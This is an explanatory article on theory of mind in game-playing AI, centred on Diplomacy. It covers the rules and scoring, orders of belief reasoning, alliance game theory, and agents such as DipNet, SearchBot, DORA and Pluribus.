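# Theory of Mind in AI Systems That Play Diplomacy and Other Games of Alliance

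## What are Diplomacy and theory of mind?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, each commanding a European great power in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Players fight over the map with armies and fleets, but every unit has the same strength and there are no dice, so a player who wants to advance usually needs help from others and spends much of the game asking for it. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict what those people will do. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on Diplomacy since the late 1980s because it mixes cooperation with competition in a way that chess and poker do not.

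### The board and the turn

The powers are Austria-Hungary (usually just Austria), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Under the sixth edition of Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players receive their countries at random, and nothing after that depends on chance. The map has 75 provinces. Of these, 34 are supply centres, which count towards victory and sustain one unit each. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other 12 centres start empty, and in most games the powers use their first moves to compete for them.

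Players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one. They talk in twos and threes, where they bargain, threaten, pass on rumours and sometimes sign written agreements, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time. Players must therefore decide whether to keep a promise before they can see whether their partners have kept theirs.

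Each game year, starting with 1901, has a spring turn and an autumn turn. After the autumn turn, each power takes ownership of any supply centre its units occupy, and keeps it until another power's unit occupies it at the end of a later autumn. Each power then builds or disbands units to match its number of centres. The first power to own 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright.

The rulebook includes a small example of a lie. The Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia is about to leave, so Germany orders its army in Berlin into Prussia and its fleet in Kiel into Berlin. But the Russian army stays. Both German moves fail because only one unit can occupy a province. The Russian army blocks the German army from entering Prussia, and the German army, still in Berlin, blocks the fleet.

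### Support orders

On any turn a unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. Fleets at sea can also convoy armies across the water. When two units of equal strength contest a province, neither gets in, and a unit already there stays put. A lone unit therefore cannot push out another lone unit. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first.

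In an example from the rulebook, a French army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy, where a German army is holding, and a second French army, in Gascony, supports the attack. The attack has strength 2 and the defence has strength 1, so the German army must retreat or disband. In the cases below, the army in Gascony is English, and the English player has promised the same support. France writes the same order in every case.

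| What the other units do | Attack against defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The English army supports the French move | 2 against 1 | France takes Burgundy |
| The English army holds instead | 1 against 1 | The attack fails |
| The English army supports, but an Italian army in Spain attacks Gascony | 1 against 1 | The Italian attack cuts the support, and the French attack fails |
| The English army supports, and a German army in Munich supports Burgundy | 2 against 2 | The attack fails |

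Only the second row involves a broken promise. In the third row, England kept its word but another power spoiled the plan. Honest partners can also fail through carelessness, since a support order works only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. An army that supports a move from Munich to Silesia contributes nothing if the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia.

A player can also support another player's unit without being asked, and the unit's owner cannot refuse. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so even a player with three units has about 17,600 possible combinations of orders.

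### Games with and without talk

Players call their messages "press". Full-press Diplomacy is the game described so far, with free negotiation before each turn. In no-press Diplomacy, also known as "gunboat", players may not send messages and learn about one another only from the orders on the board. They can still support one another's units, but they cannot arrange it beforehand.

### Draws and scores

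Outright wins are uncommon because the other powers tend to combine against any power that nears 18 centres. A game can also end in a draw on any turn if all the surviving players agree, and tournaments often stop play after a fixed year. Unfinished games need a rule for scoring each player, and that rule determines what a sensible player (or a program trained to maximise its score) will try to do.

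The simplest method is draw-size scoring, which splits the points equally among the survivors. Much of the AI research uses sum-of-squares scoring. If C<sub>i</sub> is the number of centres that player i owns at the end, that player's score is

C<sub>i</sub>² / (C<sub>1</sub>² + C<sub>2</sub>² + … + C<sub>7</sub>²).

Suppose four powers survive with 12, 9, 8 and 5 centres. The squares are 144, 81, 64 and 25, which add up to 314.

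| Centres | Equal split | Share of the 34 centres | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 35.3% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 25% | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 23.5% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Squaring centre counts rewards the leader and penalises powers with few centres. *Supply Centre Scoring (SCS)* (2020), an essay in a series on tournament scoring, objects that the method exaggerates small gaps between powers. The method also makes a player's score depend on how the rivals divide the rest of the board. A power with 17 centres scores 50% if a single opponent holds the other 17, but 85.5% (289/338) if six survivors share them, five with three each and one with two. Players noticed this early. In *A New PPSC?*, a discussion on the website webDiplomacy, one complaint is that a player who nearly wins and keeps the opposition divided can collect over 75%, while a power that survives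 with one or two centres gets almost nothing.

An outright winner scores 100% and everybody else zero. However the game ends, the seven scores add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any result in the seven-player game. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the others must lose between them, though two players can still both gain at the expense of the other five.

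### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that it "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly, and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. They then stopped the tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she understood what the actor wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. They conceded that the experiment could not settle the matter, because Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence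 of events or picking what she would have done herself. Neither would require any idea of what the actor believed.

A false belief separates these possibilities better, because the other person's belief and the truth then lead to different predictions. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test based on this principle in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it into the version that most people now know. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still thinks the marble is there. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, check that the child has followed the story.

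Twenty-three of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, passed. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, all by pointing to the marble's real location. Every child answered the control questions correctly, so forgetting the story cannot explain the failures.

Passing the classic test may prove less than it seems to. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues that used a similar story, about a boy called Maxi and a chocolate bar, but with nothing moved. Maxi's mother comes in and leaves the chocolate in the blue box where he put it. Young children still predicted that Maxi would look in the wrong box. Fabricius thinks that they tie knowing to the present situation and do not see that Maxi might remember. A child who reasons that way can pass the classic test by luck. The child assumes that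 Maxi will choose the wrong box because he cannot see the chocolate, and with two boxes there is only one wrong choice. Fabricius therefore thinks children first really understand belief at six or seven rather than four. A similar doubt applies to machines, since a machine could pass a test of theory of mind without using theory of mind in action.

Psychologists also disagree about how people understand other minds. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes the main accounts. According to "theory-theory", people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work and revise it with experience. According to "simulation theory", people imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, then use their own reasoning to work out what they would do. Cuzzolin adds that most work on machine theory of mind has gone ahead without a formal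 definition of the ability.

### Orders of theory of mind

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and researchers classify theory of mind by the number of these layers. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes what a negotiator can represent at each level, using simulated players who trade coloured chips. The same scheme can easily be applied to a French player in Diplomacy who is counting on English support for a move into Burgundy.

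With zero-order theory of mind, France attributes no mental states to England. England has supported French attacks on each of the last three turns, so France expects it to do so again. France is learning from behaviour alone, but De Weerd and colleagues point out that a zero-order player's expectations may come to match what the others want, although the player has no concept of wanting.

With first-order theory of mind, France also considers how England sees the game. France reasons that England expects a German attack on Belgium and wants to stop it, so England will be glad to see Germany lose Burgundy. France can make this prediction even if England has never supported France before.

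At the second order, France considers what England believes about France's beliefs. If England believes that France trusts the promise completely, England may judge it safe to withhold the support and use the army in Gascony for something else, so France would do well to keep a unit at home. The thought "England believes the promise will benefit England" is still first-order, however cunning England's plan is, because it doesn't involve England's view of France's beliefs.

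In principle, the nesting can go further. England might suspect that France has noticed English doubts about a French fleet near the Channel, and if France takes this into account, it is reasoning at the third order. In practice people tire quickly, and according to Premack and Woodruff, they grow uncomfortable at about four steps.

### Terms from machine learning and game theory

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, England's policy in the position above might be to support France 70% of the time and do something else the other 30%. Policies use probabilities partly because people are uncertain about one another and partly because orders are simultaneous. A player who always does the same thing in the same position is easy to exploit, so even a perfect player may need to randomise.

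A *value function* estimates how well a player will finish from a given position, for instance as an expected sum-of-squares score. A *best response* is the action or policy that gives a player the highest expected score against particular policies of the other players. Suppose France's position is worth 30% if its attack on Burgundy succeeds, 18% if the attack fails, and 22% if France stays at home to defend. If England's support decides the outcome and comes with probability p, attacking is worth 30p + 18(1 − p), which exceeds 22 when p is greater than one third. France's best response is therefore to attack if p is 70%, for an expected 26.4%, and to stay at home if p is 20%, since attacking would then be worth only 20.4%.

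An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this guarantee disappears in other kinds of game, including seven-player Diplomacy.

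Programs learn policies in two main ways. *Behavioural cloning*, a form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict which orders a person would give in each position, and the program then plays those predictions. This requires records of a great many human games. In *self-play*, the program learns without human examples by playing against copies of itself, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher scores.

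A *language model* is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next, and it can write by predicting repeatedly. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text on many subjects. In full-press Diplomacy, such a model can read and write the messages, and some programs also use one to choose moves.

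## Why do games of alliances call for a model of the other players?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can play perfectly without knowing anything about its opponent. This stops being true when a third player joins and two of the three can profit by working together. Each player's result then depends on whom the others decide to help, which a program can't determine from the board alone.

### Two players

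Suppose France and Germany are the only powers in a small war game. France can attack Munich, worth 2 points, or Belgium, worth 1, and Germany has one army, which can defend only one of them. Both choose in secret. Unless Germany defends the place France attacks, France gains the points Germany loses.

If France always attacks Munich, Germany can always defend it, so France should mix its attacks. Let q be the probability that France attacks Munich. If Germany defends Munich, France scores only when it attacks Belgium, for an average of 1 − q. If Germany defends Belgium, France averages 2q. These averages are equal when q is 1/3, and France then averages 2/3 of a point whatever Germany does. Germany can hold France to the same 2/3 by defending Munich two thirds of the time. Game theorists call this average the *value* of the game.

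France can secure its 2/3 without any opinion about the German player. This holds even if Germany knows the French probabilities, as long as it doesn't know which attack France has picked this time. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues add in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so it does no harm if the two sides have prepared different ones.

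A program can find such a strategy through self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, some self-play algorithms will solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and a large enough model. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that the programs that became superhuman at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, and none depended on spotting an opponent's weaknesses.

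Such a program sometimes wins less than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Switching to paper would win, but the opponent could then switch to scissors. Modelling the opponent is therefore optional in a two-player game. It can win more points, but the player gives up the equilibrium's guarantee.

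### Three players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy may fail even if everyone calculates correctly. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players should stand a third of the ring apart, but infinitely many arrangements allow this. If each player works out a different one, two may end up side by side. Equilibria are also harder to find. Brown and Sandholm note that no known algorithm finds them for games with three or more players in a time that stays manageable as the game grows.

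Alliances add a further problem, which game theorists study through the *majority game*. Three players, A, B and C, have 100 points to divide. Any two of them can agree to split the points between themselves, and a player without a partner gets nothing.

Suppose A and B agree to take 50 each. C would get nothing, so C offers B 60 and keeps 40. B and C both prefer this to the first deal. Now A has nothing and offers C an even split, which C prefers to 40. B is now left out, and the bidding can start again.

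No division of the points ends this cycle. If A, B and C receive a, b and c, a pair will have no reason to break away only if its members already have 100 between them:

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100, b + c ≥ 100.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300. But there are only 100 points, so the left-hand side is 200, and no division satisfies them all. An equal split, for example, fails because any two players together hold 66⅔ and could take 100. The *core* of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by making its own arrangement, so the core of the majority game is empty.

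A player also cannot guarantee itself any points, because whatever it does, the other two can join forces and leave it with 0. In the war game above, France could secure a gain of 2/3 and Germany could limit its loss to 2/3, so the two guarantees accounted for everything at stake. In the majority game, the three guarantees add up to 0 of the 100 points at stake, so a player can win points only by being in the right pair.

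Suppose now that the players can't bargain. Each secretly names one partner, and two players who name each other get 50 points each. Any such pair is in equilibrium, since neither member can get more by naming somebody else and the player left out can't change anything. There are three possible pairs, and the rules give no reason to prefer one. If A names B, B names C and C names A, nobody has a partner and they all get 0. A therefore needs to predict what the others will do. If A thinks B will name A with probability 70% and C will do so with probability 40%, naming B is worth 35 points on average and naming C is worth 20.

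Alliances shift less easily in Diplomacy than in the majority game, because armies take time to turn around and a player who changes sides may be badly placed to fight the old ally. But the basic problem is similar. Anthony and colleagues describe Diplomacy as a game designed so that nobody can win without help.

### Promises that do not bind

In the bargaining version of the majority game, a deal between two players held unless a better offer came along. Players in Diplomacy don't have even that assurance. Game theorists call a game "non-cooperative" if the players can't make enforceable agreements, so Diplomacy is non-cooperative even though its players have to cooperate.

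Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented another such game, So Long Sucker, in 1950. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) set out its rules in *So Long Sucker*. In Nash's version, each of four players starts with seven chips of their own colour. On each turn a player puts a chip on a pile, or starts a new pile, and then chooses who moves next, usually someone whose colour is not in that pile. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player with that colour captures the pile, discards at least one of its chips and takes the next turn. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless somebody donates one. The last player left wins.

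De Carufel and Jerade argue that a player can guarantee a capture only by making a deal. In their example, Yellow is short of chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red. In return, Red promises to capture a different pile and give Yellow the yellow chip in it. Yellow has to act first, and no rule obliges Red to hand over the chip after the capture.

In Diplomacy both sides act at once. Suppose that a French army in Paris is about to attack Burgundy, and England has promised support from Gascony. As in the earlier example of a best response, France should attack only if p, the probability of support, is high enough. If success would gain G compared with staying at home and failure would lose L, the condition is

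p > L / (G + L).

If an attack could gain France 1 point or lose it 1, it is worthwhile only if France's partner is more than 50% likely to keep its word. If France risks 3 points to gain 1, that likelihood must be above 75%.

England's choice depends in turn on what it expects France to do. Suppose first that the English army could take Spain, an empty supply centre, instead of supporting France.

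| England's gain | France attacks | France stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| England supports the attack | 2 | 0 |
| England takes Spain | 1 | 1 |

If England thinks France will attack with probability q, supporting the attack has an expected value of 2q and taking Spain has a value of 1, so England does better to keep its promise of support when q is above one half. If England suspects that France doesn't trust it enough to attack, England will take Spain, and France will have been right not to attack.

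Now suppose that the alternative is Brest, a French centre that the army in Paris can protect only by giving up the attack.

| England's gain | France attacks | France guards Brest |
|---|---|---|
| England supports the attack | 1 | 0 |
| England moves to Brest | 2 | −1 |

Support is worth q and treachery is worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, so treachery is better when q is above one half. If England believes France will probably attack, it has a reason to be honest when it could gain Spain and a reason to be dishonest when it could gain Brest. To judge the promise, France has to consider what England could gain elsewhere and how far England thinks France trusts it. The latter is second-order theory of mind. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about programs, which have to allow for other players breaking their word or doubting the program's.

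### Ways to predict another player

France needs an estimate of p, but assuming that England will play an equilibrium strategy doesn't help much here. When the alternative is Brest, England supports half the time in the only equilibrium, which leaves France indifferent between attacking and guarding. When the alternative is Spain, England always supports in one equilibrium and never supports in another. The English player also may not be following an equilibrium.

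France can also estimate p from recorded games. If players in England's position delivered the promised support 70 times out of 100, France can set p at 70%. A model trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded play, can refine this estimate by taking the whole position into account. It can learn customs that no calculation would reveal, such as which powers usually ally in the opening. But because it learns from many people's play, it may miss what is distinctive about this English player, and it has fewer examples to learn from in unusual positions. Programs can combine imitation with calculation. Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues built for full-press Diplomacy, predicts other players' moves from how often people make them and how much those players stand to gain.

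A third method assumes that other people reason strategically, but only for a step or two. Economists test this with a game in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A "level-0" player picks at random, for an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22. The equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0, but anybody who picks 0 against ordinary people is likely to lose, so reasoning further than the other players can be as bad as not reasoning far enough. In "cognitive hierarchy" models, a player expects to meet a mixture of lower levels, not just the level immediately below. De Weerd and colleagues cite one estimate that people take 1.5 steps on average and another closer to 0.5.

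Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed a fuller model in 2005, the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*, or interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't see everything about its situation. The agent assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, revises them after each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result. In the interactive version, the unknown state also includes the other agents' goals and beliefs. France then has beliefs about England's beliefs, which may include beliefs about France. The nesting stops at a chosen depth, where the modeled agent has beliefs only about the world.

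Suppose France thinks England is equally likely to be a loyal ally that keeps 90% of its promises or an opportunist that keeps 30%. France's estimate of p, the probability that England keeps its next promise, is then 60%, the average of the two. France uses Bayes' rule to update this estimate after seeing what England does.

| What England did | Probability that England is loyal | France's new estimate of p |
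|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| Kept a promise | 75% | 75% |
| Broke a promise | 12.5% | 37.5% |

When France needs p to be above one half, a single broken promise is enough to stop it from attacking. An opportunistic England that knows France reasons this way has a motive to keep an easy promise now so that France will risk more later. France can anticipate this only if its model of England includes England's model of France.

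If each of a Diplomacy player's six rivals could be one of two types, the player has 64 combinations to consider, even before working out what any rival believes. The calculations soon become heavy, so programs need shortcuts. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine that knows nothing about another agent should use its own way of thinking as a model of that agent's. De Weerd and colleagues built simulated negotiators that work like this. Each one works out what it would do in its rival's place, compares the answer with what the rival does, and relies less on any order of theory of mind that predicts badly.

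### What deeper reasoning adds

De Weerd and colleagues used these negotiators to measure how much each order of theory of mind helps a player. Their game resembles a contest for an ally. Two rivals simultaneously offer trades to the same partner, who accepts the better offer or refuses both. All three are trying to cross a board of coloured squares and must hand in a chip matching the colour of each square they step onto. A player gets 50 points for reaching the goal or loses 10 for each step short of it, and gets 5 for each unused chip.

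One of their examples shows what each order of theory of mind contributes. A zero-order rival chooses between two offers, each worth 70 points to itself. One would leave the partner 10 points worse off and the other would leave the partner 55 points better off. The rival takes no account of what the partner wants, so it picks at random.

A first-order player foresees this. It could also offer the partner 55 and keep 75, but half the time the rival makes the good offer and the partner then chooses at random, so the player would have a one-in-four chance of losing the deal. That makes the offer worth 56.25 on average. If the player offers 60, it keeps 70 and is certain to get the deal, so it offers 60.

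A second-order player expects its rival to reason this way and offer 60. It matches the offer for an even chance of gaining 65, which is worth 32.5. It could outbid the rival by giving up a chip that it needs to reach its own goal, but then it would gain only 5.

Each pairing played 5,000 runs, with 1,000 practice games before the game that counted. When the board, chips and goals never changed, zero-order players gained an average of 14.8 points against a zero-order rival and first-order players gained 16.8, so experience was nearly as good as theory of mind. When everything changed from game to game, zero-order players gained nothing and first-order players gained 22.0.

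In the unchanging game, second-order reasoning added nothing against a zero-order rival, since there was no deeper reasoning to anticipate. Against rivals with theory of mind, second-order players did better than first-order ones and third-order players did better still, but the fourth order brought no further gain. Much of the benefit went to the partner. When both rivals moved from zero-order to second-order reasoning in the unchanging game, their gains fell from about 15 points each to 14.4, while the partner's rose from 21.4 to 28.1. Each rival foresaw that the other would make a generous offer and had to compete with it.

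Diplomacy looks more like the changing game. Anthony and colleagues estimate that the players have between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>64</sup> legal combinations of orders on a turn, so a player will rarely see the same middle-game position twice. But the gap between 0 and 22.0 exaggerates the value of theory of mind. The zero-order players treated every new board as unfamiliar and began by believing that a partner would accept anything, so they kept demanding all the chips. A neural network trained on many games can apply what it learned from one position to a similar one. The experiment also left out trust, because the computer carried out every trade that a partner accepted.

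Thinking about other minds takes time. In *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, Berends (2024) put 60 agents in an environment where they had to trade to survive. Some had no theory of mind, and others had first- or second-order theory of mind. An agent that collected too few resources died, and a copy of a randomly chosen agent, occasionally with a mutation, took its place.

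First-order agents tended to make the best deals and zero-order agents the worst, yet in most runs only the zero-order agents survived. Negotiations between two agents with theory of mind lasted up to eight rounds longer than those involving a zero-order agent, and they often reached the limit of 50 rounds without a deal. Letting the agents remember their partners shortened the talks, but zero-order agents still usually won. Part of the delay arose because the agents with theory of mind often repeated offers that the other side had already refused, a flaw that Berends acknowledges. Many pairs also had no worthwhile trade to find, which favoured agents that gave up quickly. Still, time matters in Diplomacy too, because the negotiation periods are short.

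### The objection from poker

Pluribus, a poker program that Brown and Sandholm built, seems to show that a game with many players doesn't require a model of each opponent. It learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em entirely by self-play, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, it worked out how much better or worse one of the players would have done with other choices, and made the more profitable choices more likely in future. The main computation took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

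During a real game, Pluribus also looks ahead. It assumes that each player may continue with the strategy from self-play or with a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. To keep opponents from inferring its cards from its bets, it also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold. But it doesn't learn what particular opponents are like or adapt its strategy to how they play.

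Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25, which Brown and Sandholm describe as a very high win rate. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 big blinds per thousand hands, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant. The method worked in these six-player games even though Brown and Sandholm had no proof that it would work with more than two players.

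Anthony and colleagues reply that poker has many players but gives them little opportunity to cooperate. The rules forbid collusion. Players also tend to fold early, so a hand often comes down to two people, which is close to the kind of game in which self-play is reliable. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are crucial. The test with five copies of Pluribus is not evidence against this, because the copies didn't know who their opponents were and couldn't deliberately gang up on the human.

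Pluribus shows that self-play can succeed with more than two players. But Diplomacy is difficult because a player needs help from people who have their own ideas about how an ally behaves. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several human players, even without talking, because it had not learned what human allies expect.

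## How did learning agents cooperate without speaking?

In no-press Diplomacy, players can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or threaten a neighbour by massing armies on its border. As Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *No Press Diplomacy*, players can also propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. An agent for this game has to treat other players' orders as evidence of their intentions, and choose its own orders knowing that the others will interpret them the same way. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built a series of these agents, which differ most in how they predict the other six players.

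### Imitating people

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 games between people and trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the players. About 33,000 of the games were no-press. The players negotiated in most of the others, but the dataset doesn't include their messages.

DipNet receives the current board and the orders from the previous movement turn. For each support order, this input records who gave the support, who received it and whose province was the target, which provides evidence of who is helping whom. DipNet then produces orders one unit at a time, basing each partly on the orders it has already produced, which helps its own units work together.

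DipNet plays what a person in its position would probably have played, without calculating what its opponents will do next. Anything it has learned about allies and enemies shows up only in its own orders. Given the player's orders for earlier units, it predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time. A version that couldn't see the previous turn's orders managed 60.3%, so information about who had recently cooperated added little to what the network could predict from the position of the pieces.

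Imitation alone was still enough for DipNet to beat the best program of the time, a rule-based player called Albert. One DipNet among six Alberts won 28.9% of its games outright, while one Albert among six DipNets won 5.8%.

Paquette and colleagues then trained a second version through self-play, starting from the imitation network. The two versions were about equally strong but cooperated differently. The researchers measured cooperation by counting how often players supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column below is the product of these two percentages.

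| Players | Support orders that helped another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective cross-power supports per 1,000 support orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet, self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

People supported one another about as often in silence as in private negotiation, but the support was three times as likely to matter when they could talk. A silent player has to guess which move to support. Some of the ineffective supports were probably signals of friendship, which this measure doesn't distinguish from mistakes.

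After self-play, DipNet helped other powers more often, but its help had less effect. Frequency alone is a poor sign of cooperation. A version of DipNet that received no information about the board still gave 12.1% of its supports to other powers, but fewer than 1% of those made any difference.

### Calculating a reply

An agent can improve on imitation by working out which orders would succeed against the moves it expects. Anthony and colleagues did this during training, with a method called *best response policy iteration*. The first network imitates human players. There are too many possible orders to compute an exact best response, so the agent samples a set of candidate orders for itself and several sets of orders for its six opponents. It plays each combination forward by one turn, uses a value function to estimate the resulting positions, and chooses the candidate with the highest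 average value. After many games played this way, a new network learns to imitate the improved choices, and the cycle repeats from there.

The method assumes that opponents will play as the agent did earlier in training. The simplest version assumes they will use the agent's most recent policy. Training could then cycle, as it would in rock-paper-scissors if each new policy learned only to beat the last one. Two other versions, based on *fictitious play*, respond to a mixture of all the past policies instead.

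In games against six DipNets, under draw-size scoring, the simplest version scored 20.7% and the fictitious-play versions scored 26.4% and 19.4%. A single DipNet among six of the new agents scored between 0.8% and 2.3%. The version that scored 19.4% was the strongest of the three against opponents trained by these methods but the weakest against DipNet, the most human-like opponent in the experiment. An agent's strength against other self-play agents therefore did not reliably predict its strength against people.

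SearchBot, the agent that Gray and colleagues built later in 2020, makes its calculations during the game. It starts from an imitation policy, called the blueprint, trained on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy but only on the orders of above-average players. On each turn SearchBot does the following:

1. It lists the likeliest orders for every player, usually up to five combinations for each unit the player has.
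2. It simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it works out how much better each player would have done with each alternative, and makes the alternatives with the most accumulated "regret" more likely.
3. To judge a result, it lets all seven players follow the blueprint for two or three more turns and then applies a value function.

SearchBot assumes that every player will choose carefully this turn and then go back to playing like a typical good human. The blueprint's input includes the last turn's orders, so a simulation can reflect that people are friendlier to a player who has just supported them. An order with no tactical purpose can therefore be worth giving as a signal.

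SearchBot scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, where the average is 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues kept improving it during the three months of play, so these results come from several versions of the program. Most of its strength came from its search. Without it, the blueprint scored 20.2% against six DipNets, while SearchBot scored 51.1%.

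Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, also looked for weaknesses by playing against six copies of a program at once. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet but only 5.7% against SearchBot, where they scored only when playing as France.

SearchBot was worse at keeping the allies it needed. When another power was about to win, it sometimes kept attacking the players who could have helped prevent the win. Gray and colleagues found that in some of these positions, none of the candidate orders it considered would have prevented the loss. They also suspected that the network, which received only the board and the latest orders as input, couldn't predict well how people would behave after an attack.

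Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games and found both good and bad signals in one of them. SearchBot, playing Russia, seemed to agree an alliance with Turkey entirely through its moves, which impressed Goff. Later it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, where an army would have been more useful and would not have alerted the Turkish player.

### Self-play without human games

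The earlier agents all began with human play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) introduced DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), the first agent to learn the full no-press game without human examples.

At each position in a practice game, DORA's policy network proposes orders for every player, and the program approximates an equilibrium among them. The policy network then learns to propose the equilibrium orders, and the value function learns the equilibrium's value to each player. Because an untrained network would almost never find a good combination of orders, DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps changes that do well against the current equilibrium. It assumes that all the other players will follow this equilibrium, on this turn and afterwards.

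Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which uses the full map and the usual victory condition. They invited top players of this version and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. In the 26 games that counted, DORA won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, although France wins only about a third of games between equally skilled players. Overall, DORA clearly outperformed these players, scoring 87%, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of chance.

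In the seven-player game, the same method produced a much stranger result. Each row below gives the score of one agent playing against six copies of another.

| One agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separately trained copies) |
| Self-play from a human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

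Six DORAs easily beat any outsider. But a single DORA among six SearchBots scored below average, and among six DipNets it scored less than half of what SearchBot did. The agent in the last row was trained similarly, but it started with networks that imitated people and took its candidate orders from the human policy throughout training. It did far better than DORA among human-like players, but as badly as the other outsiders among DORAs.

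### Why conventions matter

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this result to the many equally good ways players can cooperate. Suppose a French army in Burgundy and an English army in Ruhr both border Munich, where a German army is holding. France and England want to drive it out and don't mind which of them takes Munich.

| | England supports a French move | England moves to Munich |
|---|---|---|
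| **France moves to Munich** | Munich falls | Nobody gets in |
| **France supports an English move** | Nobody moves | Munich falls |

There are two good arrangements, and each is an equilibrium because a player who departs from it alone spoils the attack. Copies of one agent that train together will settle on one of them, perhaps by accident, and it will then work every time. If people use the other, the agent will fail to cooperate with them, even though its tactics are sound. More self-play would not help, since the agent already succeeds with its own copies. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem because their equilibria are interchangeable.

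The last entry in DORA's row is the best evidence for this explanation. It compares two copies of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and each did very badly when it played against six of the other. If DORA were simply a poor player, the single copy should have done about as well as its six opponents.

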